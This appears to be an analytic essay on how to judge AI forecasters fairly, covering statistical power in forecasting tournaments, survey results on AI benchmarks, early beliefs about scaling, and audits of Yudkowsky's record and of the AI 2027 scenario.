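Suppose one forecaster really is better than another, with a long-run Brier score of 0.17 against 0.20. For comparison, someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. On any single question, luck can easily put the worse forecaster ahead. Say that the gap between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. After *n* independent questions, the average gap has a standard error of 0.2 divided by the square root of *n*. To have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true gap of 0.03 must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

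n = (2.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 350

With the tournament's 38 resolved questions, the standard error is 0.032, slightly more than the gap itself, and the chance of detecting the gap is only about 15%. The gap would have to be around 0.09 for detection to be likely. The tournament would therefore probably show "no significant difference" even if one forecaster was moderately better.

The same problem affects comparisons between whole groups. Averaging over eighty people removes much of the effect of individual carelessness and luck, but they all face the same events. If AI progress had stalled in 2023, everyone who expected it to continue would have lost points.

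The 350 questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI rarely are. When the score gaps on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions contain only as much information as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of just 0.1 between questions, 350 questions provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 10. A convincing comparison would need questions about many separate developments, such as test scores, company revenue, accidents and regulation, over several periods.

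Some questions can also give strong evidence in only one direction. The next group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. According to the institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by a ratio of 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1. A few years without dramatic events would therefore not be enough to show that people who thought such events unlikely are more accurate, while a single such event could count heavily against them.

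### The AI Digest survey

A newer survey included far more concerned people. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, invited its followers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

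Their median forecasts of test scores were good, as the table shows.

| Test | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
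| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% |

Respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside these tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The ranges for revenue contained it only 58% of the time, compared with 70% to 87% for the test scores.

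Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for a rise in the cybersecurity rating and 65% for a rise in the rating for models acting autonomously, and both rose. The median was only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, where the rating also rose. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help in creating such a threat. Specialists made a similar mistake in a Forecasting Research Institute study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts did not expect AI to cross one important threshold until 2030, but the institute found that it had already done so in early 2025.

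These results don't show that this mostly concerned group forecast AI better than the participants in 2022, because the AI Digest respondents were looking about a year ahead rather than nearly three and had later information. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. People who answered before the announcement gave forecasts that were too low, and people who answered afterwards tended to go slightly too high, so a few weeks' difference in when people answer can affect accuracy more than which camp they belong to.

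Epoch AI divided the survey's respondents into those who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. On the five tests, the early group had an average score of −0.014 and the late group +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time if there were no real difference). The early group had tended to predict faster progress, but results were above the median forecast on some tests and below it on another, so predicting faster or slower progress gave no consistent advantage.

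This is a comparison of timelines, and people with the same timeline can disagree about the danger. Most respondents in both groups were probably concerned about AI, since three-quarters of the sample were above 10%, so we can't tell from the comparison how sceptics would have done. The large number of respondents is also misleading, because they were all forecasting the same five scores. The p-value applies only to those five tests, and either group might have done better on another five.

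Even a perfect record of forecasting AI test scores might not settle the disagreement about timelines. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think human-level machines are decades away, because they doubt that the tests measure what matters. Someone who expects those machines soon could make the same forecasts, and then neither person could use the record to dismiss the other.

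### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a more ambitious project in June 2025. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people about once a month, and the organisers plan to continue for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, as the institute explains in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and about a thousand members of the public. Each question has written rules for deciding the answer, and the panellists' pay depends partly on their accuracy. Because the questions cover many subjects and come due at different times, the panel could eventually reduce the sample problem. The organisers intend to test whether people who are more accurate in the short term tend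 to hold particular long-term views.

In 2025 the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from about 4%, and to use 7% of US electricity. Individual experts disagreed widely, but experts and superforecasters mostly agreed as groups. Where they differed, the superforecasters tended to expect slightly slower progress.

By the spring of 2026 the superforecasters had moved closer to the experts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that repeated a question from the previous summer. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts'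 average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap between the groups.

One definition of AGI was a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming such a system arrives this century, the median superforecaster now expected it in 2047, slightly sooner than the median expert, who said 2050. If the two groups keep making such similar forecasts, their future scores will differ even less than they did in the 2022 tournament.

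Some of the panel's forecasts soon looked too low. One question in the same survey was about the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. When the survey opened on 20 April, the evaluation group METR had put the best model at 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, which was most of the progress both groups had expected by the end of the year.

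In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven mathematics problems in 2000, and only one had been solved. The median expert put the probability at 60% by 2040 and, according to Victoria Bazir, at 20% by 2030.

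In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that the next Millennium Prize problem would be solved in September 2031. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the solution as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. It calls the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics, both for the result and for how it was produced.

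One event can't show that a forecast of 20% was unreasonable, since one in five events with that probability should happen. But the panellists disagreed enough for the result to favour some over others. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% for 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%. Someone at 81% gets a Brier score of 0.04 on that question, and someone at 30% gets 0.49. The likelihood ratio is 2.7 in favour of the first person, before adjusting for the other conclusions that rapid AI progress has already been counted as evidence for.

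The published results don't show which of those experts were worried about extinction. People who expected AI to solve such a problem soon might include both worried researchers and enthusiasts who think advanced AI will go well. In the 2026 survey, about 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts said AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, even though the superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner. To compare the camps, the organisers would have to group panellists by the probability they give to an AI-caused existential catastrophe and publish each group's accuracy.

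## Who predicted that scaling would work, and what does that show?

Early belief in scaling is weak evidence that people who worry about AI understand it better than those who don't, because the worried group was itself divided on scaling. Some of them, such as Dario Amodei, bet on it early, but the best-known theorist of AI risk once expected computing power to matter little. In 2022, probably more than half of the language researchers who found an AI catastrophe plausible did not think scaling would be enough to solve their own field's problems.

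People who say that scaling works may mean that a model gets steadily better at predicting text as it grows, that useful abilities follow, or that the process leads to artificial general intelligence. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two, and the three have held up to different degrees.

### Lower loss

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Amodei was one of the co-authors. They found that loss followed simple formulas. For a model with *N* parameters and plenty of data, it was

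loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Ten times as much computing power, used efficiently, cut it by about 11%.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" predicted that larger models would keep improving, but not forever, since no model can predict text perfectly. Its formulas contradicted each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), though the true figure might be ten times higher or lower. The paper predicted that the scaling laws would break down at or before that point.

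The first big test came in May 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing to train. Its loss stayed close to the trend. Later models used far more computing than the supposed breaking point, and Amodei said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei* (2026) that this kind of training was still producing gains.

One recommendation from the 2020 work did not last. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the computing power to make their models five times larger but use only twice as much data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022, DeepMind's work on Chinchilla showed that developers had been training such models on too little data for their size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the scaling laws as descriptions that hold over large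 but limited ranges, with different slopes in different settings. The prediction about loss has still held up very well, but someone can accept all of it and remain sceptical about AI risk.

### Useful abilities

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would make models better at practical tasks. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which projects test scores from eight sizes of GPT-3, also warns that such scores cannot be calculated directly from the loss formulas.

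In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued more boldly that if developers trained ever larger neural networks, "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". He thought models with trillions of parameters would be affordable and useful. The essay is dated 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper appeared, but parts of it mention events from later that year.

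Branwen's general claim has held up. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that by early 2026 AI models were writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic. But Branwen did not predict GPT-3. He admits he was highly sceptical of scaling when he first took an interest in AI in 2004. The idea looked more plausible to him every year after 2010, but just before GPT-3 he thought the gains might already be shrinking. He says he knows of nobody who predicted in numbers what GPT-3 would be able to do.

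In May 2022, Branwen made more specific predictions in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He correctly expected rapid progress in video generation, and suggested that automated theorem proving might be about to improve suddenly. He also thought the large technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT's success later that year pushed them to do so, and Branwen calls this prediction his most important wrong one.

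In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), Amodei says he formed his view between 2014 and 2017. He first noticed the pattern in speech recognition, then in computer games and robotics. His 2017 document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" argued that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, data and a few other ingredients. He says he was still only about 50% sure in 2019.

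OpenAI could predict GPT-3's loss, but not when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. Amodei compares this to the weather, which forecasters can predict well on average but not for a particular day. He was also surprised by how much further scaling went after 2020. In 2020, he had wondered whether it would be more efficient to add reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.

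Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning, which makes this prediction harder to judge. Amodei counts the results as support, because his 2017 list of ingredients included goals that a model could pursue at any scale, and he says that reinforcement learning improves with more training in the same regular way. A critic could reply that little could count against a hypothesis that covers computing power, data, training time and the choice of goal. But Amodei would have been wrong if progress had stopped until someone invented a very different kind of system.

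### General intelligence

The strongest version of the scaling hypothesis is that intelligence consists of simple units and learning rules applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. In 2020 Branwen presented this as a radical theory that GPT-3 supported. In early 2026 Amodei put the chance of getting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. His remaining doubts were partly about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

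This prediction has not yet been proved right or wrong. AI systems now do some work that only leading experts could do before, but the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey did not expect AGI until 2050.

Rich Sutton's views show why the claims need separating. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods using ever more computing power win in the long run, and enthusiasts for scaling often cite it. But Sutton doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei, paraphrases Sutton as arguing that a system that learned as humans do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built exercises to learn to use Excel. Amodei accepts that this is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words, far more than any human sees, but he guesses that it doesn't matter.

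The claim that scaling will soon produce AGI is also not independent evidence of competence. It is one of the main premises behind high estimates of AI risk, so a sceptic has no reason to count belief in it as a credential. Both camps can, however, check the claims about loss and abilities.

### Predictions that scaling would stall

The most famous prediction of a stall is Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (*Nautilus*, 10 March 2022). Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and perhaps approaching diminishing returns. He said that progress was faltering on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that AI would need to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules that ordinary software uses.

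If Marcus meant that progress in reasoning was about to slow, he was wrong, because by mid-2025 AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He was right that the scaling laws are only observed regularities, and his complaint about truthfulness has held up better than his complaint about reasoning, since models still make things up. His case for combining methods is harder to judge. Today's systems are neural networks, but many also write and run ordinary computer code, so both sides can cite them as support.

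Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), he wrote that he would raise the same concerns again. The essay does make the argument about AGI, and nobody has refuted it yet. But it also suggested that limits might already have arrived, and his later summary leaves that out. That suggestion can't be scored because "may" doesn't specify a probability. His Brier score would be a respectable 0.09 if he meant a 30% chance of a stall, and a poor 0.49 if he meant 70%.

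A less famous but more definite forecast, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but this would achieve little. The Olympiad result is hard to reconcile with this prediction, although the author could fairly say that the systems behind it differed from GPT-3 in much more than size.

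On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun made the stronger claim that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it, because he believed no text explains this. Current models answer such questions easily, though many now learn from images as well as text. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says he had long advocated training systems to predict parts of their data, but did not expect the method to succeed mainly in language. He was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

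Another of LeCun's arguments has held up better. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he asks why these systems can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or learn to clear a dinner table in one go, as a 10-year-old can. His argument concerns how much practice a system needs, and it resembles the puzzle that Amodei accepts. A model can become very capable and still learn inefficiently, so LeCun can be right about this even though he underestimated what text could teach.

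### Scaling and the two camps

If belief in scaling were correlated with concern about AI, most people would fall into two opposite corners of the table below. The table includes only people whose views on both subjects are reasonably clear.

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| **Credited scale early** | Dario Amodei: co-author of the 2020 scaling laws. Geoffrey Hinton: said in 2020 that deep learning would be able to do everything | Robin Hanson (a partial case): stressed computing power and data in 2008 |
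| **Doubted scale or gave it little weight** | Eliezer Yudkowsky: expected in 2008 that a small team with little computing power could build AGI | Gary Marcus: suggested in 2022 that limits had arrived. Yann LeCun: said in 2022 that text could not teach basic physics |

Yudkowsky probably did more than anyone else to develop the case that AI could destroy humanity, and he now regards catastrophe as almost certain. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined AGI starting as "a brain in a box in a basement". According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he thought a few programmers with the right insights could write a system that would improve its own code and soon take over the world. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and later events fit Hanson's view better.

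Hanson is an imperfect example of a sceptic who foresaw scaling. He was not thinking of anything like deep learning, and he counts as a sceptic because he doubted Yudkowsky's scenario, not because he gave a very low probability of catastrophe. Jürgen Schmidhuber may be a better example. He is on Branwen's list of early believers in scaling and has publicly played down fears of AI. The others on the list are Amodei, Hans Moravec, Ilya Sutskever and Shane Legg.

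In the table, two of the three concerned people credited scale early, compared with one of the three sceptics. But if Hinton's remark was about deep learning in general and not about size, each camp has one. If Hanson doesn't count, no sceptic in the table credited scale early. Reclassifying one person changes the result so much that we can't use the table to estimate how common early credit for scale was in either camp.

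In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 327 researchers who had recently published on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). The respondents guessed that 47% would agree that larger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. More than twice as many, 36%, thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

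At least 19% of respondents found a catastrophe plausible without believing that scaling was enough, because 36% held the first view and only 17% held the second. That 19% alone is just over half of the worried researchers. Similarly, 57% said that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI, so at least 21% thought so without finding a catastrophe plausible. These minimums are approximate because the percentages leave out people who gave no opinion. Calling a catastrophe plausible is also not the same as giving it a 10% chance.

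People who predicted that scaling would work are probably more likely to be concerned about AI risk. Michael and colleagues found that people who saw recent work as progress towards AGI were also more likely to find a catastrophe plausible. But some respondents seem to have been worried for other reasons. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely than average to find a catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the harm that AI systems already do to these groups, which someone can worry about without having any view on scaling.

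Branwen dismissed what AI researchers say about risk because they had failed to foresee GPT-3. He called their comments meaningless, since they would make the same reassuring statements whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. His argument avoids circularity because it relies on past predictions rather than his own view of the danger. But he treats a divided profession as if everyone in it said the same thing, when more than a third of the researchers in the 2022 survey were not reassuring. GPT-3 had surprised Branwen too, so by his own test his earlier opinions would also deserve less weight.

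### Luck and survivorship

The early believers in scaling may just have been lucky. Researchers in the 2010s backed many ideas about how to build better AI, and whichever idea won, its supporters would now look far-sighted. The winners also got money, jobs and interviews, while people who had backed other ideas just as confidently stopped getting attention.

Amodei's own account gives this objection some support. His first job in AI was in Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu, where he was trying to build the best speech recognition system he could. He had plenty of data and computing power, so the obvious experiment was to make everything bigger. He calls what he found almost "beginner's luck", and says a young academic would have been under pressure to invent something clever instead. But luck doesn't explain why he went on to test the idea in other areas when, by his account,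 most people concentrated on the problem they were working on.

A made-up example shows how much credit a correct bet deserves. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers have unusual foresight about AI. Each of them has a 40% chance of backing scaling, and everyone else has a 20% chance. Then 40 people with foresight and 180 without it will back scaling. All 220 will look impressive afterwards, but only 18% of them have foresight. A correct bet still doubles the odds that someone has it, from 1:9 to 2:9. But it's a mistake to start by assuming that foresight is common among people who make bold bets, which is easy to do if you never hear about the people whose bets failed. Some of those people were concerned about AI too. Yudkowsky's institute, for example, set out in 2001 to create a new programming language for building AI.

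The early believers' careers also make them look more numerous than they were. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the group at OpenAI who recognised scaling early later became his co-founders at Anthropic. They worked together and saw the same results, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of separate predictions. Anthropic presented itself from the start as concerned with safety, so founding it also raised the profile of people who both believed in scaling and worried about AI. An engineer who believed in scaling, thought it safe and spent the 2020s building products would rarely have been asked about extinction. That may be one reason it is hard to find well-known people for the top right corner of the table.

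Sceptics also have careers at stake. Marcus has long championed systems that combine neural networks with symbols, and LeCun now runs his own company. If choosing work that fits your beliefs counted against you, it would count against both camps.

The best defence against survivorship is a prediction published before the result was known. The 2020 scaling laws meet that standard, because anyone can compare the formulas with GPT-3, which came out four months later. However, the formulas only cover loss. Our evidence for Amodei's broader prediction is mostly his later recollections, and how much credit he deserves for being 50% sure in 2019 depends on what other researchers would have said at the time. If a typical researcher would have put the chance at 5%, scaling's success favours Amodei over that researcher by a ratio of 10, but if the typical answer would have been 25%, the ratio is only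 2. We can't settle this by asking researchers what they remember, since Branwen observed that within months of GPT-3's release researchers were claiming to have predicted it all along.

The 2022 survey avoids much of this problem because people qualified for it by publishing papers, not by being right about scaling. It has its own biases. Only about 5% of those eligible responded, more than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, and Americans were overrepresented. But it recorded what respondents believed six months before ChatGPT, when Branwen still described scaling as a minority view.

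## How can one person's record of predictions be audited fairly?

Critics tend to quote an AI forecaster's worst predictions and admirers the best, which doesn't show how often the forecaster is right. A fair audit takes much more work, and apparently nobody prominent, whether concerned about AI risk or sceptical of it, has had one that meets every reasonable requirement. The partial audits are still useful, but they cover the concerned camp much better than the sceptical one.

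### What an audit needs

An auditor should start with everything the person predicted, or with a sample chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. Suppose Ada and Ben each made 60 checkable predictions, and Ada was right 80% of the time and Ben 50%. Ada has 12 misses and Ben has 30, so a hostile critic could find six embarrassing ones for either of them, and a reader who saw only those six couldn't tell who had the better record.

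Each prediction needs a date, a deadline and a probability. Someone has to write down in advance what would make it true, and a person with no stake in the result should then apply those rules. The audit also needs a baseline, because forecasters deserve credit only for beating a simple method, such as extending the existing trend.

The annual State of AI Report (2026) meets more of these conditions than most. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them without changing the original wording. Of the 69 predictions graded, 33 were counted as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The grading is strict about deadlines. For example, the 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This was marked as a miss in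 2019, although chips were central to the dispute by 2022.

But the authors grade themselves and don't attach probabilities, so their score of 33 out of 69 is hard to judge. If well-informed outsiders would have given each prediction a 20% chance, about 14 should have come true, and the authors did very well. If outsiders would have said 60%, about 41 should have come true, and the authors did badly. The authors warn against comparing their score with a coin flip, since most of their predictions were about unlikely events. They add that someone who always predicted nothing unusual would score well without being informative. This matters when auditing sceptics, many of whom expect nothing unusual.

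A bet from 2022 shows why the baseline matters. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study trends in AI, offered an even-odds bet to people who expected AGI soon. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a page on the prediction site Manifold, gives the terms. They would win if no more than one of several milestones happened by the start of 2026, including scores above 80% on every subject in the MMLU test and above 90% on the MATH test. Barnett later explained on the same page that he expected to lose because his timelines had been too long, and because he had failed to notice that past trends already implied a loss unless progress slowed a lot. Anyone could have taken the other side by extrapolating those trends, so winning would be little evidence of unusual insight.

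### Yudkowsky's record

The best-known audit of anyone in this dispute is probably Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, from 2022. Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argues that people should defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk no more than to other smart people who have thought about it for a long time. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which places him between the camps rather than among the sceptics.

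He gives six examples and calls two of them fairly clear-cut. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He thought it would be powerful enough to destroy the planet and that someone would almost certainly misuse it deliberately. In 2001 he apparently expected his small institute to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

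Garfinkel's third example is the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to build AGI. Garfinkel writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But the exchange Garfinkel quotes in a footnote is less extreme. Hanson brought up the figure, and Yudkowsky answered that it didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, after some years of slower progress and the arrival of nanotechnology. Garfinkel thinks the prediction is still very extreme on that reading, and it probably is, but an auditor should score the words Yudkowsky used.

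Garfinkel's next two examples are about arguments. Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, and Garfinkel thinks the arguments available then had gaps too large to justify that. In 2016 Yudkowsky relied on "coherence arguments", using a theorem about rational choice to draw conclusions about how advanced AI would behave. Garfinkel agrees with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that little or nothing follows from the theorem. Garfinkel's last complaint is that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken this mixed record into account, although he has disowned his work from before 2003.

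The examples about arguments aren't independent evidence, because someone who thinks Yudkowsky's early case was sound would count his 50% estimate as foresight. Garfinkel concedes that the point about coherence also depends on whether you accept the criticism. The predictions about nanotechnology and about AGI by 2010 don't have this problem, since anyone can see that they were wrong, but they are more than twenty years old. Garfinkel defends including the nanotechnology case because, like Yudkowsky's present view, it was an unusually confident forecast of doom from an emerging technology. That is a fair reason to count it, but one or two predictions he made when he was very young can't establish a habit.

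Garfinkel says that his examples from Yudkowsky's record are cherry-picked and that a fuller survey would surely look better. He thinks this method is fair when the person is already highly respected and often points to his own successes. The examples are evidence against a claim that Yudkowsky is hardly ever wrong, but they can't show that he is wrong more often than other people who made bold predictions over the same years. Garfinkel says he makes no claim about how his own record compares.

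Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected strongly in the comments. He called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and argued that most people who escape such criticism do so because they never made any big claims. He also thought it significant that the effective altruism community had moved so far towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This last point is weak because Yudkowsky did much to persuade that community, so its agreement is not an independent judgement.

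Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky may be an unusually innovative thinker, but that this doesn't make his probabilities more accurate than those of other researchers. He added that it matters a great deal whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Garfinkel is right when the question is who counts as a peer on the size of the risk. Ngo is right that auditors can easily reward silence, by treating someone who never commits to a prediction as having a good record when they have no record at all.

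Ngo proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence instead of ignoring him. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else in the field gives them 10%. Ngo would halve the 90% and then give it 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

This is about twice what you would believe if you ignored Yudkowsky, and Ngo considers a factor of two small when deciding which AI safety projects to fund. Shah answered that the gaps are often far larger. If AI is 99.99% likely to cause doom, preventing extinction from engineered diseases matters in only one future in 10,000, but at 50% it matters in half. Ngo's correction also depends on knowing how overconfident Yudkowsky is. The factor of two is an assumption, and measuring it would require a complete record of Yudkowsky's predictions, which nobody has compiled.

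### AI 2027 and other forecasts of fast progress

The predictions in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) are much easier to check. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027, with figures for test scores, revenue and computing power. Most of its authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group that is very worried about the outcome of AI development.

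The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. It put the overall pace at about 65% of what was predicted, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

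The 65% depends on several choices. The graders averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 separate predictions were about computing power. The mean of all 15 would have been 75% and the median 84%, so they chose the less flattering method. For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their original model, but at 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. A strict auditor would use the 66%, because it compares progress with the forecast readers saw.

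Other graders reached different verdicts. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found reality only about one month behind the scenario that autumn. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its own figure to between 70% and 90%, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By then the group had dropped its older predictions from the calculation. These included the SWE-bench forecast, one of its clearest misses, but also the 2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on schedule, so the removals didn't all work in its favour. Still, because the list changed between gradings, the two percentages don't show whether reality caught up with the scenario. The group also admitted two new misses. In the survey it was using, public concern about AI had not grown as predicted, and China did not seem to have merged its AI projects into a national effort.

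Three months later, events were ahead of the scenario in one important respect. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The same people had predicted that test scores would rise faster than they did, and had greatly underestimated how soon AI would speed up progress, which they consider the most important development.

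An auditor must also decide which of a person's forecasts to score. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers slipped to 2029 during 2025, and Eli Lifland's slipped to about 2032. In April 2026, both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed its own more cautious estimates to the project, moved from 2032 to 2031. Good forecasters should update when the evidence changes, but people who update often can always point to a recent forecast that looks sensible. A fair audit would therefore score each forecast for as long as the person held it.

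Kokotajlo and colleagues expected reality to fall behind their scenario more often than not, so the 65% figure isn't simply a failure. They explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The grading also has no baseline. If someone in April 2025 had expected progress at a quarter of the scenario's pace, their forecast would have been too slow by a factor of 2.6, while the scenario was too fast by a factor of only about 1.5. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios, but a sceptic who never wrote one can't be compared with them.

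Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, was another detailed forecast of fast progress, with AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027. A scorecard published two years later divided it into eight main predictions. The scorer judged three to be on track, including a huge rise in investment, and one to be wrong. Two were still open, including AGI by 2027, and two were too early to grade.

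The prediction marked as wrong was that freely available models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead. By mid-2026, Chinese open models were only months behind. But Aschenbrenner's defenders could read the claim more narrowly, as saying that the very best models would remain private, and on that reading it was right. The scorer had a sensible reason for choosing the broader reading, because the essay's advice about guarding secrets depends on it, but made that choice two years after publication. With only four verdicts so far, three of them provisional, the score is weak evidence about Aschenbrenner's reliability.

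Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, has come closer to a proper audit. In December 2024 she entered her predictions in the AI Digest survey, whose organisers later supplied the answers. She reports in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been too optimistic about almost every test score. She predicted $17 billion in revenue for AI companies, a little over half the actual figure. Part of that error may have come from the organisers, who had probably given forecasters too low a figure for 2024.

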